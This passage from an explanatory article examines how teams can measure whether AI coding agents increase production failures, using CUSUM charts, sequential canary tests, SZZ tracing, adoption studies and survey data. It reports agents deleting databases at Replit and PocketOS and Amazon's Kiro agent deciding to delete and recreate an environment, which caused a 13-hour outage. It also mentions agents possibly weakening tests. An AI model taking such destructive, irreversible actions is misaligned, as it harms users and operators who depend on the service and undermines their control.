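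There is little data to settle this. PagerDuty's figure comes from one customer, and Hochstein's scenario is a prediction. Tane and his critics may both be right, because they are mostly talking about different incidents. In that case, agents would shorten the typical recovery and lengthen the worst ones. Here is an invented month before and after a team adopts agents both to write code and to handle incidents:

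| | Before agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Simple failures | 8, lasting 40 minutes each | 16, lasting 2 minutes each |
| Hard failures | 2, lasting 3 hours each | 4, lasting 5 hours each |
| Median recovery time | 40 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Mean recovery time | 68 minutes | 62 minutes |
| Total time in failure | 11.3 hours | 20.5 hours |

The median recovery time falls by 95% and the mean by 9%, yet the service spends almost twice as long in a failed state. Extra simple failures lower both averages because each one adds a recovery of only two minutes. The total recovery time, the number of failures multiplied by the mean, shows the deterioration, although a single very long outage can dominate it in any one month.

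### Percentiles and thresholds

A team can learn more from its recovery times by reporting several points of the distribution. Rootly's *Incident response metrics* recommends giving the median and the 90th percentile beside the mean. In the invented month, the 90th percentile rises from 3 hours to 5 while the median falls. Brooker warns against trimmed means, which leave out the most extreme values, because the longest outages dominate what customers experience.

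Another approach is to count the recoveries that miss a deadline. GitLab's *Incident Metrics* sets targets of bringing more than 80% of severe incidents under control within 30 minutes and reducing the number that take over 60 minutes towards zero. In the invented month, the share under control within 30 minutes would rise from zero to 80%, while the number that took over 60 minutes would double from two to four. A manager who saw both figures would know that agents were helping with simple failures and that the hard ones needed attention.

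Thresholds stop one extreme outage from distorting the result, but detecting a fall in the on-time share from 80% to 60% still takes about 80 incidents on each side of the comparison. A 90th percentile based on 20 failures depends on the two or three longest. Nash also doubts that using medians makes recovery time a reliable measure. Arnott suggests sorting incidents by severity or by the part of the service affected, which makes them easier to interpret but leaves fewer in each category. With so few events, reading the account of each long failure will often be more useful than any average.

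### Control charts for rare failures

A team using a before-and-after comparison has to wait until it has collected a fixed number of deployments, whereas a control chart, a tool from factory quality control, is updated after every deployment. For rare failures, one type of chart plots the number of deployments between consecutive failures. At a failure rate of 5%, the average gap is 20 deployments, and a run of much shorter gaps is a warning that the failure rate may have risen.

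A more sensitive type, called a CUSUM chart (for "cumulative sum"), keeps a running score. Suppose the normal change failure rate is 5% and the team wants to know quickly if it reaches 10%. The chart works as follows:

1. The score starts at zero.
2. A failed deployment adds 0.69, the natural logarithm of 10%/5%, because failures are twice as likely at the higher rate.
3. A successful deployment subtracts 0.054, because successes are slightly less likely at the higher rate (90% instead of 95%).
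4. If the score would fall below zero, it goes back to zero, so a long run of good releases can't hide a later problem.
5. The team investigates when the score reaches 4.1.

The threshold of 4.1 is a compromise between speed and false alarms. A standard approximation gives the average wait for an alarm:

| True change failure rate | Average number of deployments until an alarm |
|---|---|
| 5% (a false alarm) | 4,200 |
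| 6% | 1,300 |
| 10% | 160 |
| 20% | 40 |

A team with 200 deployments a year would wait about ten months for an alarm if its rate doubled, and about ten weeks if its rate quadrupled. It would have a false alarm about once every 21 years. The chart needs less data than the comparison of two periods because it treats the old rate of 5% as known and can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. For the rise from 5% to 6% in Google's example, the average wait is still about 23 years at 56 deployments a year.

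Correlated failures can also set off the chart's alarm. Six failures in a row are enough, even if one broken configuration file caused them all. The team would want to know about that file, but the alarm would not mean that the team's failure rate had permanently doubled. A switch to larger batches can also set off an alarm, even if code quality stays the same.

### Testing a release as it goes out

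Control charts still treat each deployment as one observation, but a busy service can collect thousands of observations from a single deployment by measuring what its users experience. In a canary test, a company gives a new version to a small share of users and checks for harm before releasing it to everyone.

Checking repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. An ordinary test has its stated false-alarm rate only if the team looks at the result once, after collecting a planned amount of data. A team that looks ten times at evenly spaced points, with a 5% chance of a false alarm at each look, has about a 19% chance of at least one. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) reports that developers at Netflix repeated such tests to catch problems early. The paper presents a sequential test, which keeps its false-alarm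 rate however often the developers look.

The method works as follows for PlayDelay, the time between pressing play and the start of a video:

1. Netflix assigns users at random to the new version or to a control group with the existing one.
2. The developer chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate, such as 1%, and the smallest difference that would matter.
3. As measurements arrive, the program works out for each group what share of videos started within any given time, such as one second or five seconds. These shares form a curve for each group.
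4. The program draws a band around each curve to allow for chance. The bands narrow as data accumulates.
5. If the bands separate at any point in the harmful direction, the test stops and alerts the developer. For PlayDelay, this means that a clearly smaller share of videos started within some length of time on the new version.
6. If the bands become narrow enough to rule out a harmful difference of the size chosen in step 2, the test stops and the release can go ahead.

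The width of the bands is what makes it safe to look at any time. With n measurements in a group, the band extends this far above and below the curve:

0.85 × √[(ln ln(e × n) + 0.8 × ln(1612/a)) / n]

Here ln is the natural logarithm, e is about 2.718, and a is half the chosen false-alarm rate, because there are two bands. The test raises an alarm when the gap between the curves is more than twice this distance. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the formula gives these gaps:

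| Measurements in each group | Gap needed for an alarm |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 19 percentage points |
| 10,000 | 6 points |
| 100,000 | 1.9 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.6 points |

With 10,000 measurements in each group, for example, the test would raise an alarm if 80% of videos started within two seconds on the old version and fewer than 74% did on the new one. At 1,000 measurements, it would need a gap of 19 points, compared with about 11 for a similar test that allowed only one look at the data. The gap has to be larger because this test allows looking at any time.

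Comparing whole curves can reveal harm that comparing means would miss. Two versions can have the same average delay even though one makes more people wait a very long time. Lindon and colleagues consider an increase in very long waits a serious fault because people with slow connections are already more likely to give up on the service.

For events such as errors, the program applies the same test to the time between events. If errors occur more often on the new version, or successful starts less often, the two curves separate.

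In one case at Netflix, the test detected an increase in PlayDelay after about 65 seconds. After 100 seconds, the developers still knew only that the median delay had grown by between 11 and 255 milliseconds. In another case, a bug stopped videos from playing on several devices, and the test detected the drop in successful starts after about 11 seconds. Lindon and colleagues estimate that the older method would have taken 30 minutes or more in both cases. They chose these two successes to demonstrate the method, so the cases don't show how often it misses a fault.

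Few services have Netflix's traffic. An internal tool with 500 measurements a day in each group would need 20 days to reach 10,000, and most teams would have finished the release by then. Lindon and colleagues also note that tests on rarely used devices run for so long that viewing habits change in the meantime, which violates one of the method's assumptions.

Canary tests can also help show whether agents are making releases worse over time. A team that records every release stopped by a canary test has more events to count than one that records only failures that reach all users. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% in failures that reach all users takes about 2,300 deployments in each group being compared. Detecting a rise from 10% to 20% in releases stopped by the tests takes about 200 in each group. The team has to keep the tests and their thresholds the same, or it will mistake a stricter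 test for worse code.

A canary test can detect only harm that appears quickly in something the team measures. In the shop's first failure, customers who left the postcode blank got free delivery. A test that compared delivery charges could have caught this with enough orders, but one that compared only loading times and errors would have missed it. That test would also have missed the page that showed customers' addresses to strangers, because the page loaded normally. The direct commands that deleted the databases at Replit and PocketOS were not releases, so a canary test would not have covered them.

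Latent faults are the largest gap in detection. In Alenezi's simulation, 70% of the defects that reach production cause no immediate failure. An hour-long canary test would have little chance of finding them, and a control chart of failed deployments would not include them when they surfaced weeks later.

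## Tracing a failure to an agent

A team that detects a rise in failures still has to find out whether its agents caused it. It needs to know which change caused each failure, who or what wrote that change, and whether a person's version would have failed too. An engineer can often find the faulty change by investigating the incident, and version control may show who or what wrote it. The team can't observe whether a person's version would have failed, so it can only estimate that by comparing many changes.

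### From an incident to a change

Teams usually start by linking each incident to a deployment. The simplest rule is to pick the latest deployment before the incident began, which works for faults that appear immediately. At the online shop, however, the fault in deployment 4 appeared about two weeks later, after deployment 11, so the rule would pick deployment 11, which was harmless. Seven deployments separated the faulty release from its repair, and that number would be about 70 if agents let the shop release ten times as often.

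Alenezi suggests counting a deployment as failed if the team can link it to a production failure that needs repair within 7 days of the deployment, then repeating the calculation with windows of 3 and 14 days. A 7-day window would miss deployment 4, but a 14-day window might include it. With a longer window, the team finds more latent faults but waits longer for a final figure.

Knowing which deployment caused a failure is enough to tell whether an agent was responsible only if the deployment contained a single change. If a deployment has ten changes and agents write half of all changes, the chance that it contains agent work is 1 − 0.5^10, or 99.9%. Nearly every deployment would therefore contain agent work, whether or not it failed. Even if a person's change caused every failure, about 99.8% of failed deployments would include an agent's change.

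The team could instead compare deployments that carry many agent-authored changes with those that carry few. Suppose an agent's change has a 2% chance of causing a failure, a person's has a 1% chance, and each deployment contains ten changes. A deployment with seven agent-authored changes then fails 15.8% of the time, and one with three fails 12.3% of the time. By the standard sample-size formula, the team would need about 1,550 deployments of each kind to detect the difference reliably. If it knew which change had caused each failure, it would need about 2,300 changes from agents and 2,300 from people, or about 460 deployments in total.

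### The SZZ algorithm

Researchers often trace bugs to changes with the SZZ algorithm, which Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller published in 2005. Lyu, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating SZZ Implementations*, describe its steps:

1. Find commits that fix a bug by matching them to reports in the project's bug tracker.
2. For each line that the fix removed or altered, look up the commit that last changed it. In the version control system Git, the command for this is "git blame".
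3. Discard any commit that can't have caused the bug, such as one made after somebody reported it.

The algorithm treats the remaining commits as possible causes of the failure. At the shop, a developer might fix the delivery charge by editing the line that set it to zero. `git blame` would then identify the commit that introduced that line. But if she only added a check for blank postcodes above it, the fix would not change or remove any existing lines, so the algorithm would have nothing to trace.

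Lyu and colleagues tested six versions of SZZ on the Linux kernel. Since 2013, kernel developers have recorded in many fixes which commit introduced the bug, which gave the researchers 76,046 pairs of fixes and bug-introducing commits. Precision and recall were both between 0.40 and 0.60 for every version. Precision is the share of the commits an algorithm flags that did introduce the bug, and recall is the share of bug-introducing commits that it finds.

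More than 17% of the fixes only added lines, like the shop's extra check. In over 13% of cases, the commit that introduced the bug and the fix had no file in common. In one of these, a developer changed a constant used in several files but forgot to update one of them, and the fix was in that file. SZZ can also stop too early, at a harmless commit that changed the same line after the bug was introduced.

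Some errors come from outside the tracing step. Lyu and colleagues cite a study in which half of the commits that SZZ identified as bug fixes were not bug fixes, often because developers had filed requests for improvements as bugs. The kernel's records avoid that problem, but most companies don't have such records. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) cites a finding that the choice of method for comparing two versions of a file changes SZZ's output for 6% to 13% of fixes.

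Errors like these can make a difference between agents and people look smaller than it is. Suppose both write the same number of changes, but agents' changes introduce bugs twice as often. Agents then introduce 67% of the bugs. If half of the algorithm's suspects are wrong, and the wrong ones are picked at random from all changes, only 58% of the suspects are agents' changes. Agents' changes then seem 1.4 times as likely as people's to introduce a bug, instead of twice as likely.

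Errors in tracing bugs to commits may not be random. If an agent renames a variable in 50 files, "git blame" shows the agent as the last author of every line it changed, including lines that already had bugs. Some versions of SZZ skip refactoring, which restructures code without changing what it does, but in 2023 the tools for detecting refactoring covered only Java.

### Using an agent to find the culprit

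Language models have made the tracing much more accurate. *AgentSZZ* (2026) estimates that nearly a quarter of bug-introducing commits are out of reach of `git blame`, and uses an agent to search the project more widely. In *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits*, Risse and Böhme (2026) had an agent take short search terms from the fix and look for them in a large set of earlier commits. On kernel data, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.81, compared with 0.64 for the best earlier method and 0.54 for the original SZZ.

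In *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies*, Kondo, Kondo and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code even more freedom, letting it search the project history however it liked for each of 79 bug fixes in Java projects. Every fix had a message that identified the commit that introduced the bug, so they removed those hints and blocked internet access. In about 80% of runs, Claude Code read the list of past commits before examining any individual change. It scored 0.77, compared with 0.70 for the best of ten other methods.

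Some of Claude Code's apparent mistakes were errors in the reference answers, and others came from unclear definitions of a culprit. After the researchers revised the dataset, the score rose to 0.94. They found these problems by studying Claude Code's failures, so the revised dataset may favour it somewhat. All 79 bugs came from fixes in which a developer had already named a culprit, but a company's hardest incidents may not have one that everyone accepts.

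These methods all start from a fix. Rolling back ten changes ends the incident without showing which change was faulty, so the team can't trace the fault until somebody repairs it. The team also can't trace a defect that nobody has noticed. If the investigating agent runs on the same model that wrote the code, it may overlook a mistake that the model made, so the team should check some of the agent's answers against incidents that people have traced.

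### Labels for authorship

Once a team has found the faulty change, it needs a record of who wrote it. Several kinds of label can help, but all have gaps.

| Label | What it identifies | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Bot account | Pull requests that an agent opens under its own account | Agents that work through a developer's account |
| Commit trailer | A line at the end of a commit message that names an agent as co-author | Agents with this setting turned off, and trailers that disappear when a project merges several commits as one |
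| Developer's declaration | AI use that the developer reports in the pull request | Anything the developer forgets or prefers not to mention |
| Provenance record | Which tool wrote which lines, logged as it writes them | Code pasted in from tools outside the log |

Alenezi recommends using bot accounts and trailers where they exist, then logs of the AI suggestions that developers accepted, and declarations last. Public data contains much less of this evidence. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) gives exact counts only for agents that work through their own bot or workflow. It estimates others from the marks they leave, and large estimates can vary by 30% to 40% between runs.

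Even with a perfect log, evaluators must define what counts as an agent-authored change. If an agent drafts 100 lines and a developer rewrites 40 of them, the agent wrote 60% of the final lines. Alenezi would test cut-offs of 25%, 50% and 75%, so this change would count as agent-authored under the first two but not the third. Even when it counts, the fault could be in one of the developer's 40 lines. Alenezi would also log each agent's actions separately, with their outcome and whether a person approved them. Authorship labels can't show that an agent released a person's code or weakened a test.

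Much of the research on agents' code uses AIDev, the large dataset of agent pull requests that Alenezi cites. Rahman and colleagues point out that its labels come from information attached to each pull request and that nobody has confirmed who wrote the code, so they call the code "agent-attributed". The pull requests that researchers treat as human-written may also contain AI-generated code.

AIDev also covers agents unevenly. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) studied 33,596 of its pull requests, all from projects with more than 100 stars. Codex had opened 65% of them and Claude Code only 1.4%, so an average over all agents mostly describes Codex. Projects merged 59% of the Claude Code pull requests in this sample, far below Amplifying's more recent rate. The two samples cover different projects, but data about agents also goes out of date quickly.

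AIDev doesn't record deployments or production incidents, so researchers can't calculate a change failure rate from it. They use it to study what happens to code after a merge, such as how soon someone reverts or rewrites it. Rahman and colleagues found that the result for one agent, Devin, depended on the statistical method.

### How missing labels distort a comparison

Suppose agents and people each write 500 changes. The failure rate is 8% for agents' changes and 4% for people's, but half of the agents' changes have no label.

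| | Changes | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' changes with a label | 250 | 20 | 8% |
| Agents' changes without a label | 250 | 20 | 8% |
| People's changes | 500 | 20 | 4% |
| Everything without a label | 750 | 40 | 5.3% |

The team would compare 8% with 5.3% and conclude that agents fail 1.5 times as often as people, when they actually fail twice as often. Detecting this smaller gap would take about 1,370 changes in each of two equally sized groups, compared with 550 if every label were right.

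Better labelling would create a false trend. If all agents began to sign their work, the apparent failure rate for people would fall from 5.3% to 4%, even though the code people wrote had not changed.

In this example, the label is missing at random. In practice, developers may leave it off the changes they have edited most, or an agent without a public mark may be worse than the others. Suppose agents' labelled changes fail 6% of the time and their unlabelled ones 10%, so that their true average is still 8%. The 750 changes without a label then include 45 failures, also a rate of 6%, and the difference between agents and people seems to disappear. If the two rates are reversed, the comparison becomes 10% against 4.7%, which exaggerates the difference. A team therefore needs some idea of why labels are missing before it can correct for them.

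### Routine work and hard work

Perfect labels would not make the comparison fair, because people choose which tasks to give to agents. Here agents do worse than people on both kinds of work:

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on routine work | 3% | 2% |
| Failure rate on hard work | 12% | 8% |
| Share of their work that is routine | 90% | 40% |
| Overall failure rate | 3.9% | 5.6% |

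Agents look safer overall because 90% of their work is routine, while people do most of the hard work. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. A manager who saw only the bottom row might give agents more of the hard tasks, and failures would rise.

The useful comparison is with people doing the same tasks. In 1,000 changes, 900 routine and 100 hard, the agents had 39 failures. People would have had 26. Using agents therefore added 13 failures, a third of the agents' total, but no investigation could identify which 13. People might also have failed on some tasks that the agents got right.

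Ehsani and colleagues found that merge rates in AIDev varied widely by task. Projects merged 84% of agents' pull requests for documentation, but only 64% of those for bug fixes and 55% of those meant to improve performance. A merged change can still fail in production. But if agents' changes reach production more often when the work is easy, their failure rate in production will look better.

Task type doesn't explain every difference in merge rate between agents. Projects merged 43% of pull requests from GitHub Copilot and 83% of those from Codex. Bug fixes made up about 40% of Copilot's work and 20% of Codex's, but if Copilot had done Codex's mix of tasks, at its own merge rate for each type, its overall rate would still have been about 43%. The gap must have another cause, perhaps differences in the projects or in the difficulty of tasks within each type.

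Agents' changes also differ in how often people review them. In Amplifying's sample of 230 merged pull requests from established projects, a person had reviewed 87.5% of Cursor's and 33.3% of Claude Code's. If Claude Code's changes failed more often in production, the missing reviews could be the reason. To compare the code of two agents, a team should therefore compare changes with equal review. It should not adjust for review when measuring an agent's effect on its releases, because people may review less as a result of using the agent.

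### Assigning tasks at random

The most direct way to remove task selection is to let chance decide who does what. A team could run such a trial as follows:

1. Before anyone starts work, the team lists tasks that either an agent or a person could do, and rates each as routine or hard.
2. Within each group, a random draw gives every task to an agent or a person.
3. All changes go through the same tests and review.
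4. Somebody who doesn't know the author decides which change caused each failure.
5. The team compares the tasks as the draw assigned them, even if a person had to finish one that an agent couldn't. If the team left out such rescues, the agents would get credit for the easy tasks only.

The obstacle is the number of tasks required. To detect a difference between failure rates of 12% and 8% on hard work, the team needs about 880 tasks on each side. For 3% and 2% on routine work, it needs about 3,800 on each side. Alenezi cites a 2025 trial by Becker and colleagues in which 16 developers worked on 246 tasks with or without AI tools. The trial was large enough to find that tasks took 19% longer with AI, but if its changes had failed at rates of 8% and 4%, with half the tasks on each side, there would have been only about ten failures on one side and five on the other.

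A trial of this kind also can't detect harm that agents do to people's work. If agents produce so many changes that reviewers start to rush, people's changes will fail more often too. The difference between the two groups might then stay small even as the whole team gets worse. Researchers have to compare entire teams to measure this effect.

### Teams that adopt agents at different times

Many companies introduce agents to one group of teams after another. Researchers can use such a staggered rollout if some teams never adopt them:

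effect = change in failure rate at adopting teams − change at never-adopting teams over the same period

If the adopters' change failure rate rises from 10% to 16%, and the other teams' rate rises from 10% to 11%, the estimated effect is 5 percentage points. The remaining point is a trend that both groups share. This method relies mostly on adoption dates, so missing labels on individual changes matter less. The estimate includes agents' effects on batch size and review, as well as any change in code quality.

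Alenezi tested this approach on 5,000 simulated teams. Some adopted AI-generated code and agents in week 16, 24 or 32, and 1,510 never did. All teams shared an upward trend in defects. Alenezi simulated each adopting team again with the same random events but without adoption, which showed the true effect of adoption. Alenezi then used three methods to estimate this effect from the first set of runs alone.

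| Method | Rise in change failure rate | Error | Rise in deployment frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | 4.14 points | – | 21% |
| Before and after, adopters only | 4.53 points | +9% | 22% |
| Two-way fixed effects | 3.82 points | −8% | 18% |
| Callaway and Sant'Anna | 4.33 points | +5% | 21% |

The before-and-after estimate is too high because it counts the shared rise in defects as an effect of AI. Two-way fixed effects is a common regression that allows for constant differences between teams and for events that affect all teams in a given period. Its estimate is too low because it partly uses early adopters as a comparison for later ones. The early adopters' failure rate is still rising, so this comparison subtracts some of AI's effect.

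Callaway and Sant'Anna's method compares each group of adopters only with teams that never adopted. Its estimate isn't exact, but its 95% confidence interval, from 4.07 to 4.63 points, includes the true effect, unlike the intervals of the other two methods.

With fewer teams, random error matters more than the choice of method. Alenezi repeatedly drew smaller samples and applied Callaway and Sant'Anna's method to a year of data from each. With 12 teams, the method detected the rise in deployment frequency almost every time. With 48 teams, it detected the rise of about 4 points in the change failure rate 89% of the time. That implies a random error of roughly 1.3 points, several times the bias of any method in the table.

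It is harder to detect whether a team's capability moderates the effect, meaning that strong and weak teams respond differently. In the simulation, the change failure rate rises by 2.8 points at the more capable teams and by 5.6 at the others. The chance of detecting this difference was only 61% with 192 teams and reached 91% with 384. The difference is harder to detect because it combines the errors of two estimates.

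Estimates from real data would be less reliable, because the simulation has exact adoption dates and no mistakes in linking failures to deployments. It also assumes that when a team adopts agents is unrelated to how good the team is, whereas in practice strong teams may adopt first. Agents are now so common that a team that has never used them is unusual and may be a poor comparison. Alenezi concludes that a single team can't detect effects of this size by comparing itself before and after adoption, and suggests that organisations pool their data.

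### Matching similar changes

Teams that can't run a trial or join a large panel can match each agent-authored change with a person's change of the same type, made to the same service in the same month. With the invented figures above, matching by difficulty would correctly show that agents fail 1.5 times as often as people.

But a team can match only on what it has recorded. Suppose half of the hard tasks involve old code that nobody fully understands. People fail on 12% of these and 4% of the other hard tasks, an average of 8%, as in the table. Agents fail on 18% and 6%, an average of 12%. If developers keep all the tasks with old code and split the rest with the agents, the agents' failure rate on "hard" work will be 6%, while people's will be above 8%. The agents would again look safer, even though the comparison seems to account for difficulty.

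Matching changes by size can remove part of the effect being measured. If agents' changes fail more often because agents write larger changes, comparing only changes of the same size leaves out that harm.

### The dispute over Amazon's outages

All of these problems arose in a public dispute between Amazon and the Financial Times in early 2026. In February, the newspaper reported that Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had suffered at least two outages in December 2025 involving its own AI tools. According to The Standard, which summarises the report, engineers had let the coding agent Kiro make certain changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A system that customers used was down for 13 hours.

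Amazon blamed "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions). It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It said the interruption had affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. It called the report of a second outage "entirely false". GeekWire described the reply as unusually pointed.

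The argument resumed in March, after several outages of Amazon's retail website. One lasted six hours and kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices. Tom's Hardware reports that Amazon attributed it to a faulty code deployment. A briefing note for an internal meeting, seen by the Financial Times, described recent incidents with a "high blast radius" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the contributing factors. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) adds that the newspaper saw two versions of the note and reported that the reference to AI had been deleted before the meeting.

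Amazon replied that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools and none had involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still called the cause "unrelated to AI", because its systems had let one engineer's error spread further than they should have. It also denied that engineers working with AI tools now needed extra approval. Roytburg reports that CNBC had seen a note in which senior vice president Dave Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. The denial and the note could both be accurate if the friction applied to all engineers, whether or not they used AI tools.

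The number of AI-related outages in March therefore depends on what counts as AI-related. Amazon says AI-written code caused none, but an AI tool played some part in one. The original briefing note implied a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026) attributes multiple outages, including some at AWS, to AI-assisted code and inadequate review. That summary is AI-generated and contradicts Amazon on both points, but a researcher counting entries in the register would record it as harm from AI. Surveys that ask managers whether AI has caused an outage depend on similar judgements.

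An authorship label would not have settled whether the AI tool caused the failure in the March case. Any of the rules above would label the change as a person's because the engineer made the mistake, even though the tool had supplied the bad advice. It is also unclear whether the engineer would have done better without the tool, since someone reading the old wiki page directly might have followed it too or noticed that it was out of date.

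Amazon's defence of Kiro shows that a person could have caused the same outage, but not that a person would have been as likely to. Suppose an engineer with the same permissions would delete the environment in one of 10,000 repairs and an agent in one of 1,000. Neither could do this without the faulty permissions, but using the agent would make the outage ten times as likely. The newspaper's account of what Kiro did doesn't show that an engineer would have chosen a safer repair, either. Nobody has published how often engineers and agents make this kind of mistake under the same conditions.

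Both accounts are hard to check. Amazon sells Kiro and has an interest in clearing it of blame, while the Financial Times relied on unnamed sources and internal documents. The deleted reference could mean that Amazon hid an embarrassing cause, or that someone corrected an early guess.

### Failures with several causes

Resilience engineering, the study of how people keep complex systems working, offers a reason to reject the argument altogether. On this view, a serious failure in a complex system happens when several conditions occur together, each tolerable alone, so it has no single cause. In the Kiro case, engineers let an agent make changes, the agent chose to delete the environment, and its role allowed it to. Peer review was apparently not required, since Amazon made it mandatory for production access afterwards. If removing any one of these conditions would have prevented the outage,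 "user error" and "AI error" are both incomplete descriptions.

Dividing the blame doesn't help, because the agent's share would depend on how many conditions reviewers listed. A Shapley decomposition, which Alenezi uses to split an effect among its sources, would give each of the four conditions 25%. If reviewers noticed a fifth, such as a missing warning before deletion, every share would drop to 20%.

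The objection is strongest for incidents like this one, but many failed deployments are simpler. When the shop's delivery charge fell to zero, a missing test and a hasty review may have contributed, but removing one change ended the problem. The engineer on call only needed to know which change to remove, and that was clear.

The objection also doesn't rule out comparisons between groups. A randomized trial could show that agents' changes fail 12% of the time and people's 8%, even if every failure had five causes. But the result would hold only under the trial's conditions. With tighter permissions and better tests, the gap might nearly disappear, which is why it matters whether capability moderates the effect of agents.

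For each incident, a team can record every contributing condition it finds, including any part an agent played, without choosing a main cause. To tell whether agents are overrepresented in incidents, the team needs to compare their share of incidents with their share of all changes. If agents took part in 60% of both, they appear in incidents about as often as chance would predict. A recurring condition may be worth fixing whatever the comparison shows. For example, an access role that can delete a production environment is dangerous whether an agent or an engineer is using it.

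## What surveys and telemetry report about AI and failed deployments

Few teams release often enough to tell whether AI is causing more of their failures. DORA and several software companies have larger samples, covering hundreds or thousands of teams. Most of their results suggest that delivery became less stable as teams used more AI, at least until early 2026. But the results cover different events and periods, and nearly all come from companies that sell to software teams.

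### DORA's surveys of 2024 and 2025

In its 2024 survey of about 3,000 people, DORA found that AI adoption was associated with slower and less stable delivery. TechTarget's *Google DORA* reports that throughput was 1.5% lower and stability 7.2% lower for every 25% increase in an organisation's AI adoption.

DORA derives stability from survey answers, so the 7.2% figure doesn't mean that 7.2% more deployments failed or that the change failure rate rose by 7.2 percentage points. DORA also compared respondents who reported more AI use with respondents who reported less, so the figure doesn't show how any organisation's stability changed after it adopted AI.

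Such a difference can appear even if AI has no effect. Suppose 100 teams are rushing to meet a deadline and 100 are not. The rushed teams have a change failure rate of 20% and the others 10%, whether or not they use AI. If 80 of the rushed teams use AI heavily but only 20 of the others do, the average rate is 18% among heavy users and 12% among everyone else. The bias can also go the other way. If well-run teams adopt AI first, their good record hides some of the harm.

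DORA can't adjust for every such cause, so the 2024 result supports only the prediction that organisations using a lot of AI were more likely to report unstable delivery. That is a good reason for a team to watch its failures closely when it adopts AI, but the team can't use the result to estimate how many more failures to expect.

DORA ran its next survey from 13 June to 21 July 2025, and nearly 5,000 people responded. *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report* (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025) says that AI adoption was now associated with higher throughput and better product performance, but still with lower stability. The association with throughput had been negative in the previous survey. By 2025, 90% of respondents used AI at work, up from 76% a year earlier, so DORA was mostly comparing heavier users with lighter ones.

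DORA changed its scale between the two surveys, so nobody can calculate from them how much the stability problem grew or shrank. In 2025 it reported standardised effects, which measure differences in standard deviations. An effect of 0.1 on the change failure rate, for example, would mean that the rate was one percentage point higher with more AI use, if its standard deviation across teams was 10 points. The 7.2% from 2024 has no equivalent on this scale. The two surveys also had different respondents, so the improvement in throughput doesn't necessarily mean that any particular team got faster.

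DORA's explanation is that AI is an amplifier, which DeBellis, Storer and colleagues (2025), in *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report*, say magnifies the strengths of good organisations and "the dysfunctions of struggling ones". Harvey and DeBellis add that more changes lead to instability where a team lacks strong automated tests, mature version control and fast feedback. They say the 2025 results confirm this theory. The results fit it, but they also fit the simpler explanation that AI-written code contains more faults. In Alenezi's simulation, both faster writing and extra defects raised the change failure rate, and a survey that measured only the overall rate could not separate the two effects.

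Harvey told TechTarget that he was not surprised to see throughput improve before stability, because teams are always under pressure to move faster. His explanation implies that the stability problem should shrink in later surveys, but there may be no later DORA survey to check this against. In December 2025, DORA (2025) was still telling website visitors to wait for the 2026 survey. No 2026 annual report seems to have appeared. In July 2026, the first two items on DORA's list of publications were the report on return on investment and a companion guide to the 2025 survey. Waydev, which sells engineering metrics, has since described the annual survey as paused and called the decision defensible because AI changes too fast for a yearly report.

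The finding that AI use is associated with less stable software is more credible because Google sells AI tools to developers and gains nothing from reporting it. Google also sells cloud services, however, so it may benefit from the recommended remedy of better internal platforms.

### How Faros arrived at 242.7%

Faros, a company that sells software for analysing engineering data, reports in *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) that incidents per pull request rose by 242.7% as teams went from low to high AI adoption. The report uses about two years of telemetry, up to March 2026, from 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams.

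Faros built the figure as follows:

1. For each team, it found the two quarters with the lowest AI adoption and the two with the highest.
2. It compared the number of incidents with the number of merged pull requests in each of those periods.
3. It calculated the percentage change in this ratio from the low-adoption quarters to the high-adoption ones.

Faros reported a metric only if at least six companies had data for it and its correlation with AI use was statistically significant. A figure could therefore come from as few as six companies, even though the dataset covers 22,000 developers. The significance requirement also excluded metrics that showed no clear relationship with AI use, so the reported results look more dramatic than the full set would.

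The 242.7% rise in incidents per pull request is hard to reconcile with Faros' other figures. Monthly incidents rose by 57.9%, and merged pull requests per developer rose by 16.2%. If teams stayed the same size, incidents per pull request would have risen by only about 36%. With that increase in incidents, the number of pull requests would have had to fall by more than half for the ratio to rise by 242.7%.

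Both sets of figures could still be correct if they are averages of the teams' percentage changes. Here are two invented teams:

| | Incidents | Pull requests | Incidents per 100 pull requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 2, then 2 (no change) | 100, then 20 (−80%) | 2, then 10 (+400%) |
| Team B | 2, then 4 (+100%) | 100, then 200 (+100%) | 2, then 2 (no change) |
| Average of the two changes | +50% | +10% | +200% |
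| Both teams together | 4, then 6 (+50%) | 200, then 220 (+10%) | 2, then 2.7 (+36%) |

Team A merged far fewer pull requests and had no more incidents than before, yet the whole 200% average increase comes from that team. The increase for the two teams together is 36%. The metrics may also cover different sets of companies, since not every company records every metric. Either way, 242.7% is a poor estimate of how much riskier a typical pull request became.

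Faros interprets its ratio of incidents to merged pull requests as showing that the probability of an incident for each merged pull request has more than tripled. The ratio can't show this because it doesn't link incidents to the pull requests that caused them, and some incidents have other causes, such as an expired certificate or a failed disk. The average pull request also grew by 51.3%, so incidents per pull request would probably have increased somewhat even if each line of code were as safe as before. Faros plans to examine in a later edition whether the increase remains after adjusting for size.

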